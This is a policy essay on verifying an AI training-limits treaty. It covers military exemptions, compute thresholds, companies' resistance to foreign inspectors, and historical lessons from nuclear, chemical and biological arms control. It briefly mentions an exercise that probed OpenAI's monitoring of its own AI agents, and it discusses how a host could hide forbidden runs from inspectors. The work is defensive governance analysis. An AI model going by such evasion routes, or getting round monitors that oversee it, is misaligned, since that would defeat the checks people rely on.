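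It is harder to say how well this works in practice. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies were prominent among the suppliers, but private companies and civilian universities won contracts too. Reuters reported in 2024 that military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, and in 2025 that the arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model. The researchers and Norinco didn't need the developers' help, because Meta and DeepSeek had published the models' weights. Military use of a civilian model is therefore weak evidence that military and civilian work share a data center, and there is little public information about which Chinese data centers do both.

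In a negotiation, suspicion may matter as much as the facts. American officials who take military-civil fusion at face value will assume that any large Chinese data center might serve the army. Chinese officials can draw the same conclusion about American companies from the Pentagon's press release.

### The cryptography dispute

A commercial laboratory can also produce a military secret unintentionally. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates.

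The statement doesn't mention a pause in research. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. The NSA is also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and asking to see any significant findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less certain that every company paused. He writes that the companies haven't broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute, and that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work.

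Much of this rests on anonymous sources, but the companies confirm the secrecy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

An exemption for military sites would not have protected these findings, because they came from tests that AI companies run on their own models before release. An inspector looking for dangerous new abilities would want to read the logs of those tests. The host could withdraw the logs once it realized what was in them, but withdrawing them would also be a clue. According to Reuters' sources, Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. An inspector with access to job records would have noticed, and would have known which earlier jobs to re-examine.

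VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An inspector that could read a company's internal messages might see part of the NSA's work. One of Reuters' sources warned that some non-American cryptographers might be unable to read their own research if the government classified it. A government willing to keep researchers from their own work wouldn't show that work to an inspector that a rival trusts.

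It is less clear how long a secret like this can last. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. A treaty might therefore need to protect such a finding for only a year or two. The NSA would probably want longer, because a rival that had stored old encrypted messages could still read them after everyone had switched.

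### How nuclear inspections exempt military work

The usual remedy is to exempt military activities, and the best-known example is nuclear inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states. Its other members must not acquire nuclear weapons, and only they must accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some of them objected that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors, so President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American facilities as well.

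The resulting agreement came into force in 1980. The IAEA may inspect nuclear material anywhere in the United States except at facilities associated with "activities with direct national security significance". The US government draws up the list of eligible sites and applies this exclusion mainly by leaving facilities off it. It can also remove a site later. The IAEA chooses which listed sites to inspect and has chosen very few.

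An Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, gives the IAEA more information and wider access, including to some places that hold no nuclear material. It contains the same exclusion, which also covers locations and information associated with the protected activities. The United States can refuse access outright or use managed access, under which inspectors can enter but are not allowed to see certain things. It decides for itself what has direct national-security significance, and no outside body can overrule it.

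This broad exclusion does little harm because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so keeping inspectors out of an American bomb factory hides nothing that the treaty forbids. States without nuclear weapons have no comparable right. They may remove nuclear material from inspection for non-explosive military uses, in practice submarine reactors, but they must first make an arrangement with the IAEA. Brazil and Australia, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks about this. A treaty that limited AI training runs for everyone would put the American and Chinese armed forces, which are used to the treatment given to nuclear-weapon states, in roughly Brazil's position.

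The American wording would also cover far too much if negotiators copied it. A facility "associated with" national security could be almost any large data center owned by a Pentagon supplier. China could make the same claim about the data centers of any company that has sold something to its army.

### Chips that change task

Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A chip, by contrast, looks the same whether it is translating intercepted phone calls or training a forbidden model.

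A data center can switch between jobs quickly. A server that reads from storage at 400 gigabits a second can load a two-terabyte model in 40 seconds. Training programs regularly save their progress, so an operator can stop one when an inspector is due, run something harmless, and resume later with little loss. If the host could declare any job exempt as the job started, it could use the exemption to hide whatever it wanted.

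Even a small exemption leaves room for a large violation. At the speed used earlier for MIRI's thresholds, a data center with 100,000 H100 chips performs about 10²⁰ operations a second. If its operator reserved 1 percent of the year for secret military work, those 88 hours would allow about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the size at which MIRI's draft would ban a run. A separate military site with 10,000 H100s would reach the banned size in 28 hours.

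Scher and Thiergart propose that operators prove compliance by accounting for enough of their chips' time that the unverified remainder is too small for a violation. Any hours exempt from inspection would count toward that remainder. They also warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so dividing the exempt chips among many bases wouldn't solve the problem.

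A treaty could forbid switching chips quickly between military and commercial work. The host might have to assign particular chips to military work for a year at a time and give them their own cables and storage, so that they couldn't join a commercial training run. Inspectors could then check the boundary around the military chips without seeing the work, and the simplest boundary to check is a fence around a separate building.

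### Building the data centers apart

Harack and colleagues find that governments can reduce security concerns about later agreements by acting early. One recommended step is to build AI data centers away from military installations. An inspector visiting a commercial site would then have no reason to pass a radar station or a weapons laboratory, and the host couldn't use one as an excuse to refuse entry.

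American policy has been going the other way. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which both do nuclear weapons work. The Air Force offered companies leases on land at five bases. Federal land is attractive because the government already owns it and some of it has power lines and guards. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly take an interest in data centers. A commercial site far from any base would need its own protection.

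Separate chips are also expensive because military demand is uneven. An army might need 2,000 H100s on an average day and 10,000 in a crisis. In a shared data center, it could borrow the other 8,000 when it needed them. If it had to own them, it would spend about $250 million, at the 2025 price, on chips that would be idle most of the time. Those idle chips would also worry the inspecting state, because they are spare capacity where its inspector can't go.

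Separation can also slow military work. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing software features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the location of the chips. But closed government systems often get new features late, and officers who can see what civilians in rival countries are using will resist any rule that keeps them further behind.

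Putting military AI in separate data centers wouldn't separate the models, since the army would still use adapted copies of commercial ones. It would also require the host state to disclose where its military computing is. Baker considers that manageable, since nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities and the superpowers even shared those of their nuclear weapon bases. His optimism about secrecy depends on inspection methods that protect private data, which he says still need development. Exempting military sites also wouldn't reveal sites that a state never declares, and early IAEA inspections repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites.

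### How wide an exemption?

A wide exemption for military AI work would make the agreement useless, because each side could move its forbidden training to a military site and would have to assume that its rival had done so, but a narrow exemption may prevent the agreement, because defense ministries would advise against signing. The Pentagon insists that AI suppliers let it use their models for all lawful purposes, so it would probably start by asking for a wide exemption.

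Negotiators could compromise by exempting the use of models but not their training, since armed forces mostly need to run existing models. The limits on network traffic that Scher and Thiergart studied would allow a group of chips to answer prompts but make it very inefficient for that group to join others in a large training run. An inspector would only have to confirm that the limiting hardware was in place, and wouldn't need to know what anyone asked the model. The groups would have to be small, though, because a group of 128 H100s could reach MIRI's upper threshold by itself in about 90 days. Armed forces would also want to keep training models on their own secret data, and some of that training might still need inspection.

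The other possibility is a quota, under which inspectors would count the chips that enter a military site but never look at what the chips do. The size of a safe quota depends on what the treaty forbids. If no run may exceed 10²⁴ operations, as in MIRI's draft, 32 H100s working for a year could break the rule. That is only four ordinary servers, too few for any army to accept. If the limit were 10²⁶, the equivalent number would be about 3,200 chips, enough for substantial military use. Both numbers would have to fall as training methods improved, so the two governments would have to renegotiate the military's share every year or two.

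## Why might AI companies refuse even if their governments agreed?

If a treaty and its implementing law require an AI company to admit an inspector, the company can't simply refuse. But it can lobby against the treaty beforehand, ask for exemptions, go to court, or cooperate slowly. Governments would have to take this resistance seriously, because private companies run most of the frontier data centers in the United States and employ most of the people who understand them.

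No government has asked an AI company to admit a foreign-trusted inspector, so there are no refusals on record. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers. But a company can support research on such tools without agreeing to let an inspector trusted by the Chinese government read its code.

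### What a company has to lose

Under American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. At an AI company, this covers the mix of training data, the tasks used in post-training, and the methods that let each chip serve more customers. It also covers the results of failed experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, and that much of the rest went to experiments. A rival that saw the results would know which experiments to skip.

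AI companies rely heavily on secrecy to protect these methods. A company has to publish a method to patent it, and it would then have little hope of proving that a competitor was using the method inside a data center in another country. Drug makers are better protected because they can publish a pill's formula and still stop others from selling the pill for years.

Treaty inspectors would also look at the very information that companies keep secret. In October, Anthropic explained why it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Inspectors have to check both to enforce a treaty that limits training runs.

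Companies may also refuse because they have promised their customers confidentiality. Banks, hospitals and law firms use AI models on the understanding that outsiders won't read what they type. An inspector who only checks training could mostly avoid reading their prompts, though a dishonest host could disguise a forbidden run as work for a customer. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft are in a more awkward position, because one of their buildings may run jobs for many companies. An inspector there would be asking the provider to reveal those companies' secrets, when it has promised each of them not to look at their jobs itself.

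Shareholders have funded the company's technical lead, and directors who volunteered to show it to a foreign government would have to justify that decision to them. This duty to investors is a weaker reason to refuse than it sounds, though, because directors would have to obey a law that required inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI are also both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Investors are more likely to matter before a treaty is signed, when they can press the company to lobby against it.

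### Why a rival's inspector is worse than a regulator

A rival government's inspector comes from a country whose companies compete with the one under inspection. Treaty inspectors also usually have immunity from prosecution, and they go home when their posting ends. By contrast, a federal official who leaks an American company's trade secrets commits a crime, and the official's agency doesn't sell AI. If a foreign inspector leaked secrets, the company might never find out, and would notice only that a competitor's next model was better or cheaper than it expected.

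American AI companies already complain about much smaller leaks than foreign inspectors could cause. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek that month. Anthropic had already stopped selling to companies controlled by Chinese owners.

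These accusations come from competitors, and they support Anthropic's lobbying for tighter limits on chip sales to China. They are still good evidence of what the companies would say about an inspector. Distillation uses only answers that any paying customer can see, and a company that defends even those from Chinese developers is very unlikely to volunteer its code and experiment logs.

### Chemical makers and drug makers

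American chemical makers backed proposals for international inspections of their industry in the 1990s, but American drug makers fought proposals to inspect theirs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors to commercial plants whose products could help make them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, worked with the negotiators for years and helped shape the rules on confidential information. From 1988, governments staged trial inspections at plants in their own countries. The first American trial took place in early 1989 at a West Virginia plant owned by the chemical company Akzo. Companies learned from the trials which records an inspector needed and which equipment to cover up.

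The trials were an easy test because most of the people acting as inspectors were fellow citizens with no interest in stealing anything. Opponents of the treaty could cite Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who told senators that experts had worked out a rocket propellant's formula from soil and water samples taken near propellant plants. The trade association lobbied for the treaty anyway, and the Senate approved it in 1997.

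The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to relevant sites, including commercial ones. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug makers' trade group, was willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

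Trial inspections had gone fairly well outside the United States. In the early 1990s British officials practiced at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and Canada and the Netherlands ran a joint trial at a large vaccine factory. The British concluded that inspectors could do useful work there without taking commercial secrets. The United States did much less, and although Congress called for American trials in 1999, few had taken place by the time Washington rejected the protocol.

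In 1994, under an agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia, Russian teams visited two sites owned by the American drug maker Pfizer. One of them, in Indiana, was a plant that the US government had built in the Second World War to make biological weapons, and Pfizer had later used it for antibiotics. By later accounts, the Russians treated this history as grounds for suspicion, and the visits helped turn the American drug industry against the protocol.

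The difference probably had more to do with money than temperament. Countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention would lose the right to trade certain chemicals with members, and the chemical makers' association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out. Drug makers stood to lose nothing comparable if the biological protocol failed. They were used to regular plant inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration and by some foreign regulators, whose approval they needed to sell abroad.

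Chemical and drug makers also had different secrets to protect. Much of a chemical maker's know-how lies in temperatures, pressures and catalysts spread across a large plant. A visitor who learns some of it can't necessarily copy the product. A drug maker may depend on a particular strain of microbe, which a visitor could carry out on a swab and grow. Visits to drug plants would also have proved less, since the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons.

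The Bush administration might well have rejected the draft protocol even without the drug makers' lobbying. Among other objections, it wanted to protect American biodefense work and thought the protocol wouldn't catch cheats.

AI companies look more like drug makers than chemical makers in what they have to hide, because their secrets are easy to copy and the same equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work. Governments could still give them the incentive that chemical makers have to accept inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only states with a certified system of AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips, and that only developers that accept oversight should be able to gather large numbers of them. This might work well on Chinese companies, which want more American-designed chips than they can buy.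 American companies would have the same incentive only if their own government threatened to withhold chips from them.

### What AI companies have let evaluators see

The companies' behavior in 2026 shows that they can tolerate substantial inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. They are to report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and he wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit them too.

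The first partner Anthropic announced was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so a government that distrusted Anthropic would hardly take Accenture's word instead.

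METR's access is the better test, because METR takes no payment from Anthropic and publishes what it finds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. One project had started before the public commitment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount, and the use of AI.

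A treaty inspector would ask for much the same list and would also be interested in METR's conclusion. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Other companies have given outsiders less access, or access for shorter periods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Updates* also list a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI's own pilot of embedded evaluators began only in November.

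The White House has pushed in the same direction. President Donald Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026): controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary.

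*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the Accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it more critically, as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Both descriptions seem fair. The companies promised to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company that chooses its own partner never has to choose one that Beijing trusts.

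### Do companies object to inspection or to foreigners?

AI companies' treatment of friendly outsiders suggests that they care most about who controls the information once an inspector has seen it. Whether the inspector is foreign also seems to matter. Amodei puts embedded evaluators first in his plan and coordination with authoritarian governments last, to be attempted as far as possible, and he says that such governments must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

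Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that Anthropic had given METR, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything it liked. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three reviewers had seen only an internal report, so there was less to redact.

Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers, which include American companies.

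Anthropic removed evidence, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted material. An AI inspector that read everything and sent out only a verdict would work much like this. However, METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR can accept its judgment, but a rival government would want to see the evidence and argue about it.

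Anthropic has already turned down a foreign legislature's request for redacted information. In November the chair of the British House of Commons' business and science committee wrote to the company about the redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on December 4 and declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, calling the material highly commercially sensitive (White, 2026). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and described the matter as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

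Anthropic lets UK AISI test its models, so being foreign doesn't disqualify an inspector. But a company may still refuse to share its training secrets, even with an ally such as Britain. A parliamentary committee can publish what it receives and has no particular skill at guarding such secrets. The Chinese government could guard them well enough, but it would have every reason to pass them to Chinese companies.

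Each company would have to trust an inspector's security as well as its honesty, because attackers could steal the company's secrets from the inspector. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may see, but it still had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later somebody systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive. An inspector with access to every frontier company in two countries would attract more capable attackers.

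### If the secrets leak anyway, what does inspection cost?

The AI Frontiers commentary that proposes whole-lab inspection responds that letting inspectors in changes little, because a state can already steal what they would see. Researchers move from company to company, publish papers and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government can bribe or coerce an employee, break in through networking software, or plant spyware in hardware before it arrives. If a country raced ahead, leaks would soon let its rival catch up.

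There is good evidence for part of this argument. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for copying files about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was involved with Chinese companies. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND assessment that no AI company could then reliably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders from stealing its models, let alone a leading intelligence service. The companies have had two years to improve since then, and any improvement weakens the argument, because an inspector adds more risk when a company's secrets are otherwise safe.

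Spies could steal most of an AI company's valuable secrets and still learn very little about whether it was complying. A spy needs only one good source to obtain a new training method, whereas an inspector has to see nearly everything to confirm that no forbidden run is taking place. If spies could learn everything that goes on inside the company, the rival government wouldn't need inspectors. If they learn only some of it, inspectors would reveal the rest, and it's hard to know whether most of the valuable secrets have already leaked.

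The speed of a leak also matters, because a company keeps its advantage until rivals learn its methods. Suppose those methods normally take nine months to reach a rival. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given result to a third each year, as estimated earlier, the rival must use 2.3 times as many operations to match the company. A training run that costs the company $1 billion would then cost the rival about $2.3 billion. If an inspector shortened the delay to one month, the rival would pay only about $1.1 billion. But if the rival is only three months behind, as some estimates of Chinese models suggest, it already pays about $1.3 billion, and inspection would reduce the company's advantage by much less.

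A treaty would reduce the damage further while it lasted, since neither side could use stolen methods for a forbidden run. Either side could still use methods that make permitted models cheaper to run. And if the treaty collapsed, the rival would keep everything its inspectors had learned.

Authorized access is also more useful to a rival than theft of the same files. A thief gets fragments, has to guess which ones matter, and may worry that the company planted false ones, whereas an inspector can ask an engineer what a file means. The company can dismiss an employee who steals, fix the security flaw and go to court, as the American authorities did with Ding, but it can't do any of this to an inspector who is entitled to look.

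The two sides' losses might also be unequal. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models and described their methods, so American inspectors would find fewer secrets than Chinese inspectors would. The two governments may also use what they learn differently. The US government has long said that it doesn't steal trade secrets to help American companies, and in 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would do so by hacking. American officials have since accused China of breaking that promise. Chinese officials have little reason to trust American assurances either, given the NSA's reported break-in at the telecoms company Huawei.

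Inspection could favor the United States in one respect, though. AI Frontiers singles out Chinese nationals working at American AI companies as possible targets for coercion, and few Americans work at Chinese ones. If Beijing already has the better chance of recruiting insiders, mutual inspection would give Washington information about Chinese laboratories that it would struggle to get by spying. But that information would go to the American government, and American companies would still lose their secrets. They could therefore have good commercial reasons to fight a treaty that was in their country's interest.

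## Why did the Soviet Union resist on-site inspection in the test-ban talks?

Between 1946 and 1963, American and British negotiators repeatedly asked the Soviet Union to let foreigners check nuclear activities on its soil, a request similar to the one a host state would face over an AI inspector. Soviet leaders usually refused, or set conditions that amounted to a refusal. Many papers from both sides are now public, so historians can compare the reasons these leaders gave with what they had to hide.

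### Two early refusals

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. Stalin was also building a bomb in secret, and inspectors would probably have found the project before its first test in 1949. The two sides were still arguing in 1957 about whether controls or the ban should come first, according to the historian Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

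At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other plans of their military sites and allow each other to photograph them from the air. The proposal became known as Open Skies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that he considered it a spying scheme. The exchange would also have been uneven, because Soviet officials could already learn much about the United States from published maps and newspapers, while Western governments knew little about the Soviet interior. A year later, American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union without permission, and they continued until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960.

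### The experts' control posts

By 1957 both sides wanted a smaller first step, and a ban on nuclear tests seemed to be one. Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before the diplomats began. Khrushchev suspected a delaying tactic but agreed, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958.

Over 30 sessions, the experts in Geneva discussed how to detect explosions by sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and tremors in the ground. They recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 staffed control posts, according to a newspaper dispatch of the time, Papers Past's *Geneva Report*. They concluded in their joint report that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. Underground explosions were the hardest to detect, and the experts had measurements from only one, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT).

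The Soviet delegation made real concessions at this conference, including limited flights to collect radioactive debris. But the American embassy noted, in the State Department's *Telegram 248 From Moscow*, that none vitally affected internal security or secrecy, and that the West hadn't really asked for any that did. Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, described the conference in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article in the agency's journal. The journal's editors hinted in their introduction at the article's significance for intelligence.

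When talks opened that October, Soviet negotiators argued that the experts had settled the matter, so the ban could start at once and the controls could follow. They had some evidence that they could monitor tests from far away. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Soviet Union had detected 32 American tests in the Pacific between April and July, more than Washington had announced.

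The negotiators then disagreed over who would staff the posts. The Soviet Union didn't want international crews on its territory, and Papers Past's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported that in February 1959 it objected to them even in India, Sweden and Mexico. Protecting Soviet military secrets can't explain an objection to foreigners in Mexico, so Moscow evidently also worried about who would write the reports. In 1961 it demanded that three administrators run the system together instead of one, because Khrushchev didn't believe that any official could be neutral. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records his complaint that the American plan would subject Soviet defense "to the will of a third party".

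### Telling an earthquake from a bomb

In October 1958 the United States exploded seven more devices underground, five of which produced useful signals. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. At a 1959 meeting with his American and British counterparts, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied that the Americans were only trying to justify more inspections (*Telegram From Secretary of State Herter to the Department of State*).

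Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to examine the new data, and Barth has studied the transcripts. Much of the argument was about how strong a tremor a given explosion produces. With M for the magnitude of the tremor and Y for the size of the explosion in kilotons, the two sides drew different lines through the same few explosions:

- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
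- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The difference mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. On the American figures, about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be at least as strong as such an explosion, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was about small bombs.

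The Soviet scientists got their line partly by leaving out readings they considered unreliable, including those from two stations in California and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers away. The Americans accused them of distorting the numbers, and the Soviets accused the Americans of choosing a magnitude scale that made explosions look weaker.

The American delegation also presented a theory that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In theory, this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a bomb twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would escape detection. The Soviet delegation called it speculation. An American experiment in 1966 confirmed the effect, but it used a very small explosion and measured a reduction by a factor of about 70. Nobody had shown that a state could secretly dig a cavity large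 enough for a large explosion.

Barth found that every scientist's position in these disputes matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He found no sign that the American scientists had orders to disagree with the Soviets, or that the Soviet scientists didn't believe their own arguments. The data were sparse enough that honest people could interpret them in the way that suited their governments.

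### From twenty inspections to seven

Seismographs couldn't identify every tremor, so the Western plan let inspectors visit the sites of some suspicious ones. They would look for drilling equipment, disturbed ground or radioactive gas, and perhaps drill for debris. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a yearly quota of visits, and most of the later bargaining was about its size.

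| Period | Inspections a year the West asked for in the Soviet Union | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to mid-1961 | About 20, then 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to fall 1962 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 (last formal demand) | 0 |

In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists suggested a way to get around the problem with sealed, unmanned seismic stations, known as black boxes, which would record tremors inside the Soviet Union without foreign staff. Khrushchev offered three. President John F. Kennedy replied that all three sites were outside the most active earthquake zones, where the boxes would have been most useful, and asked for several around Kamchatka and Tashkent (Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). He also wanted foreign observers to check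 the boxes periodically. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them, and by April the two sides were fairly close on this point.

The United States and the Soviet Union came no closer on inspections, partly because of a misunderstanding. In the fall of 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal talks with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. The Soviets understood Dean to say that Washington would settle for two to four inspections a year, and in December Khrushchev accepted what he took for an American offer. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed this. Dean was still disputing Kuznetsov's account in February 1963 (Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*).

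Kennedy wrote privately of an "honest misunderstanding" (Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*), but Khrushchev thought the Americans had tricked him. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited him in April 1963, recalled Khrushchev saying that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections on the grounds that this would bring a treaty, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told a White House meeting on April 5 that neither side could understand why the other rejected its number, which was two or three for Khrushchev and seven for Washington, according to the National Security Archive's summary of the tape (*April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk* and others).

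The two sides hadn't agreed on what an inspection was. Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev in April 1963 that he wanted to fix the number of inspections before the procedures, while they wanted to settle most of the procedures first (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963)). They suggested a quota covering several years, so that a government could make more visits in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one. Newspapers reported a plan for 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Khrushchev didn't take up the proposal.

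### Why did three or seven matter?

A hypothetical example shows how much difference four extra inspections would have made. Suppose the Soviet Union secretly carried out five small underground tests in a year, seismographs couldn't tell them from earthquakes, and inspectors picked at random among all the unexplained tremors. The table gives the chance that the inspectors would visit the site of at least one test.

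| Unexplained tremors, including the five tests | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% | 68% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% | 100% |

With 100 unexplained tremors, going from three inspections to seven roughly doubles the chance of catching a cheat. Reducing the unexplained tremors from 100 to 20 helps even more, even with only three inspections, so black boxes in the right places could have helped more than additional inspectors. Real inspectors would have done better than chance by choosing the most suspicious tremors, though they might also have visited the site of a secret test and found nothing.

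No calculation of this kind shows that seven inspections are enough and three too few. Someone has to decide how large a chance of detection would deter Moscow, and how much a few small secret tests would matter if deterrence failed. Daley calls both figures political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. He draws on the historian Nancy Gallagher, who found that measurements limit what negotiators can reasonably claim but don't determine what they will call adequate.

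New research suggested that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Americans had assumed. Time reported that American instruments had detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away. These scientific advances allowed Washington to ask for fewer inspections than it had in 1960, but they gave Kennedy no technical reason to stop at seven rather than five.

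The Soviet figure had even less to do with seismology. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in January 1963 that he considered inspection unnecessary and was allowing two or three visits only for the sake of an agreement. He saw the visits as a political concession, and the Americans objected that there were too few.

### A treaty without inspectors

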